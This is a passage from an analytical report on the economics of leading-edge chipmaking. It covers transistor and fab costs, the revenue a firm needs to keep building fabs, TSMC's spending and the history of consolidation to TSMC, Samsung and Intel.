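The other costs may well have risen more slowly. McKinsey attributes about 35% of the lifetime cost of production to equipment and 10% to 15% to construction. The rest goes on materials, utilities, maintenance and labour. If those shares hold at the leading edge and only equipment and construction costs rose, by a factor of 1.8, a wafer would cost about 40% more. Each transistor would then have become cheaper if the number of working transistors per wafer rose by more than 40%.

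Poor yields on large chips could account for part of the gap. With one defect per ten square centimetres, scattered at random, about 90% of one-square-centimetre chips would work but only 45% of eight-square-centimetre ones. Bajarin's inputs also include the price of wafers, so some of the increase may be TSMC's profit margin. At $8 per billion transistors, near the bottom of the range, the increase would be 1.5-fold, which is easier to reconcile with the cost of the fabs.

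So transistors on large AI chips have probably stopped getting cheaper with each new generation, but it is much less certain that their cost has doubled. Defects ruin a smaller share of smaller chips, so the transistors on those chips may still be getting cheaper or may have become only slightly more expensive.

Today's low transistor prices mostly reflect earlier gains. Potter gives the example of an AMD processor with 9.9 billion transistors on sale for $650, or less than a hundred-thousandth of a cent per transistor. In 1954, the transistors in the first transistor radio cost $2.50 each, about $29 in 2024 dollars. The price per transistor has fallen more than 400 million-fold after inflation, but that total doesn't show how much it changed from one recent generation to the next.

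### Why buyers still pay

Smaller transistors also tend to switch faster and use less power, so some buyers may pay more for them. Suppose an AI chip has 100 billion transistors. On Bajarin's central figures, they cost about $540 to make at N5 and $1,100 at A16. If the newer chip does the same work with 300 watts less and runs non-stop for five years, it saves about 13,000 kilowatt-hours, worth about $1,050 at 8 cents each. That is nearly twice the extra $560 for the transistors. A data centre that cannot get more electricity gains even more, because it can run additional chips on the power it saves.

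Bajarin argues that buyers of AI chips have therefore stopped judging them by cost per transistor and instead consider computing power per watt, the amount of text a model can process per dollar of equipment, and the revenue a cluster of machines can generate. Sellers also have room to absorb higher costs. Bajarin puts gross margins on AI processors at about 75 per cent, so making one costs only about a quarter of its price. If silicon accounts for half of that quarter, doubling its cost and passing on the whole increase would raise the price by one-eighth.

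This works much less well for cheap phones and other products whose buyers mainly want a lower price. A phone that is idle most of the day saves little electricity, and its maker can stay on an older process. Every kind of chip used to move eventually to the newest process to become cheaper, but Bajarin expects the leading edge to become a premium tier for customers who can earn back the extra cost.

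Much of TSMC's revenue already comes from such customers. Hutcheson points out that high-performance computing, mostly for AI and data centres, brought in 57% of it in the third quarter of 2025. He argues that the demand is for running AI models as well as training them, citing Google's Gemini, whose monthly output grew from 9.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in April 2024 to 480 trillion a year later. But heavy use does not prove that AI companies earn enough to keep buying chips at these prices.

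Bajarin argues that without AI, the end of cheaper transistors would probably have limited how far and how fast the leading edge could advance much more severely. No one can test that claim directly, and Bajarin's firm sells research to investors in chip companies. But if transistors no longer get cheaper, a chipmaker can recover the cost of its next fab only from customers who will pay more for speed and lower power use, and most new demand from such customers now comes from AI.

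## How much revenue a chipmaker needs to keep building fabs

A chipmaker that spends 35% of its revenue on capex needs about $23 billion in yearly revenue to pay for one new $20 billion fab per process generation. Including process research raises the figure to roughly $31 billion. TSMC expects about $176 billion in revenue in 2026, far more than it needs to stay at the leading edge and enough in principle to support several companies there.

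### The condition for one firm

Let R be a company's yearly revenue, k its capital intensity, C the cost of a new fab and T the number of years between generations. Over one generation the company spends kRT on capex. It can afford the next fab if kRT is at least C, so it needs

R ≥ C/(kT)

With C = $20 billion, k = 0.35 and T = 2.5 years, R must be at least 20 ÷ (0.35 × 2.5), or $22.9 billion a year. If T is three years, the minimum falls to $19 billion. TSMC took about three years between its two latest generations, starting volume production of its 3-nanometer generation, N3, in late 2022 and of N2 in late 2025.

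Without outside money, a company can't raise k above the share of its revenue left as cash after running costs and taxes. For TSMC that share was about 60% in 2025. A weaker company that kept only 25% would need at least $32 billion in revenue to build the same fab.

By the same condition, a company in 2010 needed $3.4 billion to $5.7 billion in revenue to keep building fabs, which then cost $3 billion to $5 billion each. MIT Technology Review put the revenue of GlobalFoundries, a foundry that the processor maker AMD had spun off the year before, at a little over $2 billion. GlobalFoundries therefore needed outside money, and it was already sharing the cost of developing new processes with IBM, Samsung and four other companies.

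### What a half-empty fab costs

Suppose a fab has fixed costs of F a year and could make W wafers a year, but runs at a fraction u of that capacity. If each wafer also needs v in materials and power, then

cost per wafer = F/(uW) + v

Bajarin puts the cost of N2 capacity for 600,000 wafers a year at about $29 billion. Depreciating that over five years comes to $5.8 billion a year. This illustration assumes that materials and power cost $5,000 per wafer and that customers pay $20,000 per wafer.

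| Share of capacity in use | Cost per wafer | Yearly profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $14,700 | $3.2 billion profit |
| 80% | $17,100 | $1.4 billion profit |
| 64% | $20,000 | about zero |
| 50% | $24,300 | $1.3 billion loss |

In this example, halving output raises the cost per wafer by two-thirds. The real effect would be larger, because a fab also has to keep most of its staff when orders fall. Brian Krzanich, then head of manufacturing at Intel, told MIT Technology Review that "the most expensive thing on the planet is a half-empty fab".

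A half-empty fab also makes the next one harder to afford. If a company spends a share k of its revenue on capex, a fab that cost C has to bring in C/k over its working life to pay for a replacement at the same price. For the N2 capacity, that is $83 billion at k = 0.35. At $20,000 per wafer, a full fab brings in that much in about seven years and a half-empty one in about fourteen.

Even the full fab will no longer be at the leading edge by then, so older fabs have to supply much of the money for new ones. In the third quarter of 2026, N2 brought in 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue and the three generations before it brought in 71%, according to the company's October earnings call (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*).

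Keeping fabs full has done more for TSMC's profits than raising prices. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst estimated that the average price of a wafer had risen about 20% a year for two years. Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, replied that higher prices in recent years had only just covered inflation in tools, materials and labour. He named high utilisation first among the other sources of higher profit.

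A fab takes two to three years to build, so its owner has to estimate demand well in advance. Wei, TSMC's chairman, told analysts in January that a careless decision on that year's capital spending would be "a big disaster". In July, Wei said that customers' forecasts, though each given in good faith, add up to more than the true demand. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate and checks the progress of the data centres meant to receive the chips.

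### How many firms a market can support

Let M be the yearly revenue of the whole leading-edge market. If every firm needs at least C/(kT), the market can support at most

N = MkT/C

firms. If k and T stay constant while M grows at a rate g and C at a rate c, then after t years

N(t) = N(0) × ((1 + g)/(1 + c))^t

The table starts with 25 firms and a market growing 8% a year.

| Growth in the cost of a fab | Years until 25 firms become 3 |
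|---|---|
| 19% a year, Rock's law | 22 |
| 11.4% a year, the pace since 2010 | 68 |
| 8% a year, the pace since 1995 | never |

Rock's law alone would explain a fall from two dozen leading-edge firms to three in about two decades. At the slower pace measured since 1995, the price of a fab explains any of the fall only if the leading-edge market grew by less than 8% a year. For the number of firms to fall that far in 22 years, the amount each had to spend must have risen about eightfold relative to the size of the market. Some other cost must have been rising too, or a few firms must have taken most of the revenue.

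In *The Impact of Innovation and Market Demand on Market Structure*, Siebert and Zulehner (2008) compared the growth of costs and demand among makers of DRAM, the main working memory in computers. The number of firms rose from 15 in the generation of 1978 to about 24 in the mid-1990s, then fell to 15 in 2001 and 11 in 2004. Because few companies publish what it costs to enter a new generation, Siebert and Zulehner estimated these sunk costs from firms' decisions to enter, produce and leave. They concluded that demand grew faster than sunk costs until the mid-1990s and more slowly afterwards.

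The estimated entry costs came close to the reported cost of building a plant, a useful check because the model did not use those reports. For a fixed capacity, the reported cost rose about 12% a year from $500 million in 1985 to $2.5 billion in 1999, then about 9% a year to about $5 billion in 2007. Faster-rising plant costs therefore do not explain why the number of firms started to fall. The bigger change was in demand growth, which dropped from 3% to 1%.

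Those demand figures are probably quarterly, like the data behind them, which would make them about 13% and 4% a year. If so, the formula for N predicts a fall from 24 firms in 1995 to about 16 by 2004. The actual number in 2004 was 11, so the formula correctly predicts a decline but underestimates it by about a third.

### Research, extra fabs and unequal shares

A company also has to develop the process that its new fab will use. Huang said in January that TSMC had spent $167 billion on capex in the previous five years and $30 billion on research and development. If D is yearly spending on research and i is the share of revenue available for capex and research together, the condition becomes

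R ≥ (C/T + D)/i

TSMC's research averaged $6 billion a year. Figures from Albrecht and colleagues, reported by the Conversable Economist, suggest that research takes roughly 10% of revenue on top of capex, so i = 0.45 is a reasonable value. The minimum revenue is then (8 + 6) ÷ 0.45, or about $31 billion a year. A rival might need less revenue, since TSMC's research also covers packaging and older processes. It could also share the research with others, as GlobalFoundries did.

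TSMC builds several fabs for each generation. With three $20 billion fabs instead of one, the minimum revenue would be $67 billion. But a company that builds three fabs because it has three times the orders is no worse off than a company with one, so extra fabs raise the minimum only if a single fab cannot match the unit costs of a group. Some evidence suggests that it cannot. Wei expects the cluster of fabs in Arizona to raise productivity and lower costs, and TSMC shifts work between its N7, N5 and N3 lines when one generation has spare capacity, which a company with one fab cannot do.

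The formula for N also assumes that firms divide the market equally. At a minimum of $31 billion per firm, a $100 billion market has room for three equal firms. If the leader takes 60%, the remaining $40 billion supports only one rival, and if it takes 70%, the remaining $30 billion is slightly too little for any. The actual market in 2026 will be larger than in this example, since TSMC's sales of advanced chips alone will be well over $100 billion.

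### Sutton's theory of sunk costs

So far, we have assumed that each firm's minimum spending doesn't depend on the size of the market. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained why this minimum may rise as the market grows, which would keep the number of firms small.

Sutton distinguishes two kinds of sunk cost. An exogenous sunk cost is a cost of entry set by technology, such as the price of the smallest efficient plant. If the market doubles and this cost stays the same, more firms can afford to enter. An endogenous sunk cost is one that firms choose to take on to make their product more attractive, usually through research or advertising. A larger market makes this spending more worthwhile, because improving a product costs the same however many customers buy it.

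Suppose a chipmaker could gain another 10% of the market by spending $5 billion on research, and that it keeps half of the extra revenue as profit. The research would earn $1 billion a year in a $20 billion market, but $7.5 billion a year in a $150 billion market, where it would pay for itself within a year. The leaders will therefore spend more in the larger market, and any company that wants to sell to the same customers has to match their spending or charge much less.

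If competing requires spending a fixed fraction f of the whole market's revenue each year, the number of firms is at most

N = iM/(fM) = i/f

The number of firms the market can support doesn't depend on the market's size, which cancels out. With i = 0.45 and f = 0.15, there is room for three firms whether the market is worth $50 billion or $500 billion.

The leader can also raise the minimum revenue its rivals need, at little cost to itself. If TSMC doubled its research spending from $6 billion to $12 billion a year, the extra $6 billion would be 3.4% of its 2026 revenue. A rival with $31 billion in revenue would have to spend an additional 19% of it to match the increase, and the minimum for a one-fab company would rise to $44 billion.

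Economists have tested the theory by comparing industries. *Market Structure* (Sutton, 2007) reviews fifteen years of this work, known as the bounds approach because it predicts the lowest level of concentration an industry can have, but not the exact number of firms. Symeonidis found that larger markets in British manufacturing were less concentrated where sunk costs were exogenous, but this relationship did not hold in industries that spent heavily on advertising or research.

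Leading-edge chipmaking has both kinds of cost. Any company can in principle buy the tools for a fab at the going price, but how good its manufacturing process is depends on how much it chooses to spend on improving it. The theory also applies only if customers will pay for improvement, which buyers of AI chips do.

TSMC's recent accounts support only part of the theory. Operating expenses, which include research, rose by about a quarter between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, while revenue rose by about 40%. TSMC, the market leader, is spending more as the market grows, but its spending is growing more slowly than the market, so f is falling and there should be room for more firms. One year of unusually fast growth may be misleading, though, because a company can't expand its research staff as quickly as its sales.

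### TSMC's spending in 2026

In October, TSMC raised its forecast for revenue growth in 2026 to about 44% in dollar terms and left its capital budget at $60 billion to $64 billion, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) also reports. Its capital intensity has barely changed in two years:

| Year | Revenue | Capex | Capital intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
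| 2024 | $90 billion | $29.8 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $122 billion | $40.9 billion | 34% |
| 2026 (forecast and budget) | $176 billion | $60–64 billion | 34–36% |

In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Huang said that revenue had grown faster than capex in the past few years and that the company did not expect "a sudden surge in capital intensity". But if TSMC spends its full budget this year, capex will have grown slightly faster than revenue since 2024. TSMC may spend less than that, because it spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months and would have to spend at least $19.4 billion in the last quarter to meet its budget, well above the $13.8 billion it spent in the third.

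TSMC plans to spend 70–80% of the budget, or $42 billion to $51 billion, on advanced processes. That would buy two $20 billion fabs a year, or five or six in a 2.5-year generation. TSMC has nearly 20 plants under construction worldwide, including packaging plants. Unless these cost much less than $20 billion each on average, the budget will have to keep rising, and Wei expects it to. 张 cites forecasts for 2027 that average $75 billion, with UBS at $90 billion. If revenue grows 25% next year, capital intensity would be 34% at the average forecast and 41% at UBS's.

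The company can afford this without borrowing. In the first nine months of 2026, its operations generated NT$2.4 trillion (about $76 billion) in cash, nearly twice its capex. It held another $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September.

### Why there has been no quick entry

TSMC's revenue is growing several times as fast as the cost of a fab, so the market should be able to support more firms. The profits are also attractive. TSMC's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, was 58.7% in the third quarter, and the company cannot meet demand for its chips.

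New competitors have not appeared partly because there has not been enough time. Wei estimates that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. Developing a new process, building the capacity for it and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. A company that responded to TSMC's 36% growth in 2025 would reach high volume between 2030 and 2032.

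For most of that time it would have no leading-edge revenue, so R in the condition would be close to zero. One $20 billion fab and five years of research at TSMC's average rate would cost $50 billion before the company sold many wafers. Its fab would also start out mostly empty, so each wafer would be expensive to make. TSMC starts each generation with paying customers and income from older fabs.

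Customers can't switch quickly either. Wei said in January that a chip designer needs two to three years to make full use of an advanced process and another one to two years to bring the product to volume production. Designers have to commit to a new manufacturer before it has shown that it can deliver, and the manufacturer has to build its fab without knowing which of them will commit. Albrecht and colleagues, writing for the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), also describe the risk that a new manufacturer ends up with an expensive, idle plant.

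Samsung and Intel are better placed than a newcomer because they already have fabs and advanced processes. Samsung is also making very large profits from memory, and Intel has US government support. When analysts asked whether this money threatened TSMC, its chairman, Wei, said that competition depends on technology, manufacturing and customers' trust, and that changing chipmakers is not like buying milk from a different shop. He has an obvious interest in telling investors this, but Albrecht and colleagues also argue that money alone cannot supply the know-how.

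It is less clear how much of TSMC's expansion is meant to keep rivals out. In April, Wei said the company plans capacity around customer demand, not competitors. In July, asked whether pressure from competitors affected those plans, Wei said the company always considers the competition. By October, the company was saying it did not intend to leave business to others. A market leader with unfilled orders would expand anyway, so the fabs TSMC is building are weak evidence that it is trying to keep rivals out.

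If delay is the main obstacle, new leading-edge suppliers should appear in the early 2030s, provided demand lasts. If Sutton's mechanism is stronger, TSMC will have raised the cost of competing by then. The cost of building the same capacity is already rising, and Huang expects it to rise again at A14, the generation due in 2028.

One wealthy newcomer, Elon Musk, announced a chip factory project called Terafab in early 2026. His company Tesla buys chips from TSMC. In October, Wei said that TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, provided that TSMC operates the plant. Such a deal would add a fab but not another leading-edge manufacturer.

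## How leading-edge chipmaking narrowed to a few firms

Around 2002, about 25 companies could make the most advanced logic chips, the kind that process data rather than store it. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel have kept up since. Rising costs explain roughly half of the drop in number. Foundries probably explain much of the rest, because they make chips for other companies, which let those companies stop building fabs without leaving the business.

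### Counting the manufacturers

The often-repeated figure of 25 leading-edge chipmakers goes back to very few sources. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) reports that the number of manufacturers with a leading-edge fab fell from 25 in 2002–03 to four in 2014–16: Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries. These numbers come from 2017 slides by Stacy Smith, then Intel's head of manufacturing and sales. Intel was holding open days for journalists and analysts that year. EEJournal's *Intel's Semiconductor Secrets* (2017), a report on the March event, suggests that Intel wanted to rebut talk that it had lost its lead, and a chart showing nearly all its rivals dropping out would have helped it do so. The report also warns of "a healthy dose of Intel's preferred interpretation".

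Other counts support it, though. The research firm IC Insights counted 22 integrated manufacturers, companies that make chips to their own designs, at the 130 nm generation and only two at 22/20 nm, according to Evertiq's *Major IDMs increasingly rely on foundries for Logic production*. That count excludes foundries. WikiChip's *Technology Node* names 27 companies at 130 nm, but two of them did not exist at the time. The Chinese foundry HLMC dates from 2010, and SkyWater took over a fab in 2017 from Cypress, which is also on the list. Removing these two leaves 25 companies, made up of 22 integrated manufacturers and the foundries TSMC, UMC and SMIC. So Intel's figure probably has the same basis as IC Insights', with three foundries added. Including Chartered, a Singapore foundry that GlobalFoundries later bought, would make it 26.

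The last column below leaves out HLMC and SkyWater throughout. It also leaves out UMC at 14 nm and SMIC at 14, 7 and 5 nm, because they were years behind the leaders, and GlobalFoundries at 7 nm, because its process never went into production.

| Generation | Approximate year | Companies WikiChip lists | Adjusted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2001 | 27 | 25 |
| 90 nm | 2003 | 19 | 18 |
| 65 nm | 2005 | 14 | 13 |
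| 45/40 nm | 2007 | 14 | 13 |
| 32/28 nm | 2009–10 | 10 | 9 |
| 22/20 nm | 2012 | 6 | 6 |
| 14 nm | 2014 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 nm | 2016 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 nm | 2022 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 nm | 2025 | 3 | 3 |

*A Brief History of the Foundry Industry, part 2* (McLellan, 2013) lists nine integrated manufacturers with their own 45 nm fabs, and all nine are on WikiChip's list. Its six companies at 22/20 nm also match WikiChip's, though it includes planned fabs. The count is therefore reliable to within one or two companies.

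The count covers only logic chips, however, so it leaves out companies that make only memory. A company with one small line counts as much as TSMC. Generation names also differ between companies. Intel's 10 nm process is comparable to what foundries call 7 nm, so a company can look a generation behind when it is level.

### How foundries pooled demand

Before foundries existed, almost anyone who wanted to sell chips had to pay for a fab. *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry* (Albrecht, Manne and colleagues, ICLE, 2025) quotes Morris Chang, who founded TSMC in 1987, recalling that many designers at companies like Texas Instruments wanted to start their own businesses but couldn't raise the money for manufacturing. According to the paper, some designers instead rented spare capacity from larger chipmakers, which put their own products first and might steal the designs. Because TSMC sold no chips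 of its own, it had no competing products to prioritize and no reason to steal its customers' designs.

Separating design from manufacturing also required technical changes. Design software became standardised, and foundries began giving customers kits that described what their processes could make. A designer could then prepare a chip for a fab on another continent without learning the fab's trade secrets.

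Few chip companies could have justified building their own fab. In 2012, a company needed about $3 billion in sales to rank among the 25 largest chip suppliers, according to Design & Reuse's *Pure-Play Foundries and Fabless Suppliers are Star Performers*. A fairly small fab, starting 10,000 twelve-inch wafers a month, also cost about $3 billion. If the 25th-largest company spent 20% of its sales on capital expenditure, roughly the industry average, it would need five years to pay for that fab, and by then the process would be about two generations old. A company that used a foundry instead paid only for the wafers it ordered.

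Pooling also makes demand steadier. Suppose n customers of equal size each have orders that typically vary by a share s from year to year, and that the correlation between any two customers' orders is r. The variation in the foundry's total orders is then

s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

If each company's chip demand swings by 30% (s = 30%), a company with its own fab has to absorb the full swing. For a foundry with 25 customers whose demand is uncorrelated, the swing in total demand falls to 6%. Chip demand tends to rise and fall together, so a correlation of 0.25 between customers may be more realistic, which makes the foundry's swing about 16%. The foundry can still keep its fabs much fuller than most of its customers could keep their own.

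Albrecht and colleagues write that the number of chip design companies grew from dozens to thousands. Nvidia, Qualcomm and Broadcom grew without owning leading-edge fabs. So chip design became easier to enter in the same decades that chipmaking became harder, and the falling number of manufacturers is a poor measure of how many companies were competing to sell chips.

Integrated manufacturers moved to foundries more slowly. In 1998, Motorola announced that outside companies would make half its wafers within four years. Its former chip business, Freescale, still outsourced only 28% of its wafers in 2011, according to Design & Reuse's *IDMs Rapidly Transitioning Logic Production to Foundries* (2012). But by 2012, Toshiba, Renesas, Sony and Fujitsu had also turned to outsourcing, and nearly every integrated manufacturer except Intel and many memory makers was trying to hold capital spending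 to 10% of sales.

As these companies cut back, the ten biggest spenders' share of the industry's capex rose from 55% in 2005 to a forecast 77% in 2012, according to Design & Reuse's *Five Companies to Account for 64% of $61.4B Semiconductor Capex in 2012*. TSMC's *Market/Business Summary* reports that foundry revenue grew 16% in 2012, while the chip market as a whole shrank 2%.

### AMD, IBM and GlobalFoundries

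AMD, Intel's only real competitor in PC processors, gave up its fabs in March 2009. McLellan attributes the decision to the difficulty of filling a fab's capacity. A $3 billion fab depreciated by about $1 billion a year, and McLellan estimates that supporting it took a chip business of perhaps $5 billion a year. AMD was about that size, so a single fab would have needed all of its business. AMD transferred its manufacturing to a company owned mainly by the government of Abu Dhabi, which became the foundry GlobalFoundries. AMD remained a part-owner and customer, and the fabs could now take orders from other companies too.

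IBM found it harder to leave chipmaking. In October 2014, it agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its chip business, including fabs in New York and Vermont. The payment equalled roughly two years of losses, as the business had lost about $0.7 billion before tax in 2013 on $1.4 billion in revenue. IBM (2014) called it a "subscale business" and expected the problem to get worse at 14 nm and 10 nm, which would need new tools, more capacity and more development. In IBM's accounts, research, development and engineering made up 85–90% of the discontinued business's expense, so developing new processes was a large part of the burden, in addition to the price of the fabs.

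IBM kept its chip research and server designs. GlobalFoundries (2014) said it would be the sole supplier of IBM's server processors at 22, 14 and 10 nm for ten years. It also planned about $10 billion of capital spending over 2014 and 2015. That was an average of about $5 billion a year, more than its entire 2012 revenue of $4.3 billion, so it still depended on its owner's money.

GlobalFoundries stopped at 14/12 nm when it put its 7 nm process on hold indefinitely on 27 August 2018. Executives had said the previous October that 7 nm chips would be in at least limited production by the end of 2018, according to IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development*, and GlobalFoundries had already installed an EUV scanner.

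Tom Caulfield, the chief executive, blamed a shortage of customers. He said fewer fabless companies were designing chips for the most advanced processes because they wanted to get more use out of the money they had spent on each generation (GlobalFoundries, 2018). Thompson and Spanuth's figures make this plausible. In 2018, the fixed costs of getting a specialised chip made were about $80 million on a leading-edge process, compared with about $30 million on an older one. GlobalFoundries was also losing its leading-edge customers, since AMD was already working with TSMC on 7 nm chips.

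Caulfield's explanation may be incomplete, since companies rarely admit in a press release that they can't keep up. But it is consistent with the company's plans for its chip-design unit, which GlobalFoundries made a separate subsidiary so that the unit could buy 7 nm capacity from other foundries. Some customers still wanted 7 nm, but too few to fill another fab.

### The same narrowing in memory

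Foundries alone did not cause the consolidation, because memory chip makers kept their own fabs and their number fell too. Siebert and Zulehner's count of DRAM makers fell by more than half between the mid-1990s and 2004. By February 2013, only four groups were at the leading edge of memory as a whole, according to Hutcheson's *From the Front Lines* in The Chip Insider (2013): Samsung, Hynix, Toshiba, and Micron with its Taiwanese partners Nanya and Inotera. Only three of these groups made DRAM, since Toshiba made flash memory instead.

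Price slumps often determined when a company left the market. One maker's DRAM is much like another's, so a surplus lowers the price for everyone. Companies with sunk costs keep producing at a loss. Germany's Qimonda became insolvent in January 2009 after a long slump, and Japan's Elpida filed for bankruptcy in February 2012. Micron bought Elpida the following year.

Slumps pushed out the weakest DRAM makers, and the high cost of entry kept new companies from replacing them when prices recovered. The number of DRAM makers had grown in the 1980s despite slumps. By the 2000s, however, a newcomer had to pay several billion dollars for a plant and then wait for the next upturn to earn it back.

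Hutcheson thought consolidation had made memory prices more stable, because four groups could control production better than a dozen. He also believed that consolidation at the leading edge had "likely reached an end" in both memory and logic. For memory, he was right for at least the rest of the decade. EMSNow's *Revenue per Wafer Rising As Demand Grows for sub-7nm IC Processes* still lists four main suppliers around 2020. It groups Kioxia, formerly Toshiba's memory business, with its partner Western Digital.

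Hutcheson's forecast for logic proved wrong within two years. He had expected IBM, New York State and Abu Dhabi to keep GlobalFoundries at the leading edge, and European governments to do the same for STMicroelectronics. IBM gave up its own fabs in 2014, STMicroelectronics does not appear on WikiChip's list after the 32/28 nm generation, and GlobalFoundries stopped developing leading-edge processes in 2018. Logic companies could have a foundry make their chips when the next fab looked too expensive, but DRAM companies had to keep investing, merge or close.

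### How much of the fall did cost cause?

Thompson and Spanuth consider it "very plausible" that rising fixed costs caused the consolidation. By their figures, the cost of a leading-edge fab rose 11% a year over 25 years, or 13% including process development, while the chip market grew only 5% a year. The average surviving company could keep up with these costs only by taking over the market share of those that left.

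Their growth rates, 13% a year for costs and 5% for revenue, imply that the number of firms the market can support falls by about 7% a year. At that rate, the 25 companies of 2002 would have fallen to about ten by 2015, but the actual number was four. So cost growth reduced the number by a factor of about 2.6, and something else by a further factor of about 2.4.

Even that may overstate the effect of cost. New fab prices rose more slowly, by roughly 6.5% a year between 1999 and 2010. With that figure, and without process development, the formula predicts a fall from 25 firms to only about 21.

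The timing also suggests that the rising price of fabs was not the main cause. The number of leading-edge chipmakers fell from 25 to nine between 2001 and 2010, when the price of a fab was rising slowly. It has stayed at three since 2018, although prices have risen much faster.

A better explanation is that the smallest competitive fab came to make more chips than most companies could sell. The move from eight-inch to twelve-inch wafers in the early 2000s more than doubled the number of chips on each wafer. McLellan writes that most chip companies could no longer use all the capacity of a cost-competitive fab, even if they could afford to build one. A company that could afford a $3 billion fab by selling all of its output would be ruined if it could sell only a third.

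Foundries made this worse for the remaining integrated manufacturers. Each company that stopped building fabs took its orders to a foundry, which could then build more capacity and learn from making more wafers. By 2012, TSMC's revenue had reached $16 billion, nearly four times that of GlobalFoundries in second place. In 2019, TSMC was the only pure foundry (one that sells no chips of its own) to offer a 7 nm process. EMSNow reports that TSMC's revenue per wafer that year was 13% higher than in 2014, while revenue per wafer at GlobalFoundries, UMC and SMIC had fallen by 2%, 14% and 19%.

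Large customers added to the concentration. In 2010, Apple asked TSMC to make the processors for its phones. TSMC took half the order, borrowed $7 billion and invested $9 billion to have a fab ready in eleven months. Apple split production between TSMC and Samsung for a time, but according to Albrecht and colleagues its engineers found managing two suppliers "nightmarish", and Apple moved all the production to TSMC. A customer that uses two foundries has to prepare its design twice because their processes differ. Customers with the most advanced chips therefore tend to choose one supplier, even though that leaves them dependent on it.

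Some critics blame policy instead. Employ America's *A Brief History of Semiconductors* (2022) argues that the United States lost its lead because its policy supported new ideas but neglected to get new techniques into factories. The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, blames two decades of weak antitrust enforcement, exclusive deals and patent abuse. Albrecht and colleagues reject the antitrust explanation and attribute the concentration to economies of scale.

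American policy may well have affected where the surviving fabs are, but it does not explain well why there are so few, because companies in Japan and Europe left the leading edge in the same years under different governments. The antitrust argument is harder to rule out, since exclusive deals could have helped TSMC once it was ahead. But the number of manufacturers had already halved by 2005, well before TSMC became dominant. As late as 2013, Hutcheson estimated that IBM and its partners had twice TSMC's share of leading-edge logic production.

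Export controls came too late to cause the fall in the number of leading-edge chipmakers. The United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to SMIC, China's largest foundry, in December 2020, two years after the number had fallen to three. SMIC was already behind in 2019, when its most advanced process was 14 nm. The controls now affect whether it can catch up. According to the OECD, a fab needs EUV scanners for 5 nm and below, and the Netherlands has not allowed ASML to sell them to China.

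### Intel had the money

Intel is the clearest example of a company that had the money to stay ahead but still fell behind. It had spent $183 billion on research and fabs over about a decade, according to Thompson and Spanuth. At the March 2017 event, Intel claimed to be three years ahead of every other manufacturer and said its upcoming 10 nm process would fit 2.7 times as many transistors into a given area as its 14 nm process.

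Intel designed its 10 nm process to work without EUV, using multi-patterning on older scanners for the finest layers. Chips proved very hard to make this way, and in 2018 Intel postponed the process to 2019, five years after its 14 nm generation. TSMC began offering its comparable 7 nm process in 2018 and passed Intel.

Albrecht and colleagues think Intel's choice not to commit to EUV when TSMC did, in 2014, was not unreasonable given what it knew. At the time, the masks had far too many defects and the light-sensitive coatings were too slow for mass production. But both companies had to choose years in advance, so Intel could not fix the mistake just by spending more once it became clear. In 2024, Intel spent $16.5 billion on research and development, more than two and a half times TSMC's $6.4 billion, although Intel's figure also covers designing its own chips.

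Albrecht and colleagues interpret this more optimistically. They argue that firms compete anew in each generation, so a leader can lose its position and a high market share does not prove lasting power. Intel's fall supports the claim that leaders can lose their position, but there is less evidence that a company can come back. No company has joined the leading three since 2018, and TSMC has kept the largest customers through several generations. Albrecht and colleagues also expect the number of firms to keep falling.

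Intel's recovery since then has been partial. It cancelled one process, 20A, and began mass production on the next, 18A, in late 2025. With 18A, it became the first foundry, ahead of TSMC, to mass-produce chips with power wiring on the back of the wafer. But outside customers had ordered few wafers, and Intel said in 2025 that it might cancel the following generation, 14A, if it could not find a major outside customer.

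Samsung has had a similar problem. It was about to delay its new fab in Texas for lack of customers when Tesla placed a large order in 2025. Both companies could pay for new fabs but struggled to find enough customers to fill them.

### Governments as investors

In 2009 Abu Dhabi bought into AMD's fabs, which became GlobalFoundries. It was the first government to take over the funding of a leading-edge American chipmaker's fabs. Its money kept GlobalFoundries developing leading-edge processes until 2018, when the company stopped. This shows that a state owner can also decide the next generation is not worth the cost.

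The United States mostly supplements private money. Under the CHIPS and Science Act, it awarded TSMC $6.6 billion in grants towards its first three Arizona fabs, about a tenth of their $65 billion cost. In 2025, Congress also raised the tax credit for investment in chip factories from 25% to 35%. At that rate, a $20 billion fab could receive up to $7 billion, so the credit can be worth much more than the grants. TSMC could have paid for these fabs itself, so the aid probably affected where it built them more than whether it could stay at the leading edge.

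Intel needed the help more. In August 2025, the US government converted $8.9 billion in grants and a defence award into shares, which gave it about 10% of the company. SoftBank agreed to invest $2 billion and Nvidia $5 billion. The three investments total $15.9 billion, less than the price of one new leading-edge fab. With its 18A process in mass production, Intel remains one of the three leading-edge chipmakers. The government's money makes it less likely that Intel will drop out for lack of cash, but Albrecht and colleagues doubt that money can give it the customer relationships a foundry depends on.

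Japan is trying to create a new leading-edge manufacturer. Eight large companies, including Toyota and Sony, set up Rapidus in 2022 with ¥7.3 billion, about $50 million. The government had committed around ¥1.7 trillion by 2025, more than 200 times as much. IBM, which gave up its own fabs in 2014, is supplying the 2 nm technology. Rapidus began running a pilot line in Hokkaido in April 2025 and planned to start mass production in 2027, so it does not yet count as a leading-edge manufacturer. Like any newcomer, it has no older fabs to bring in money while it looks for customers.

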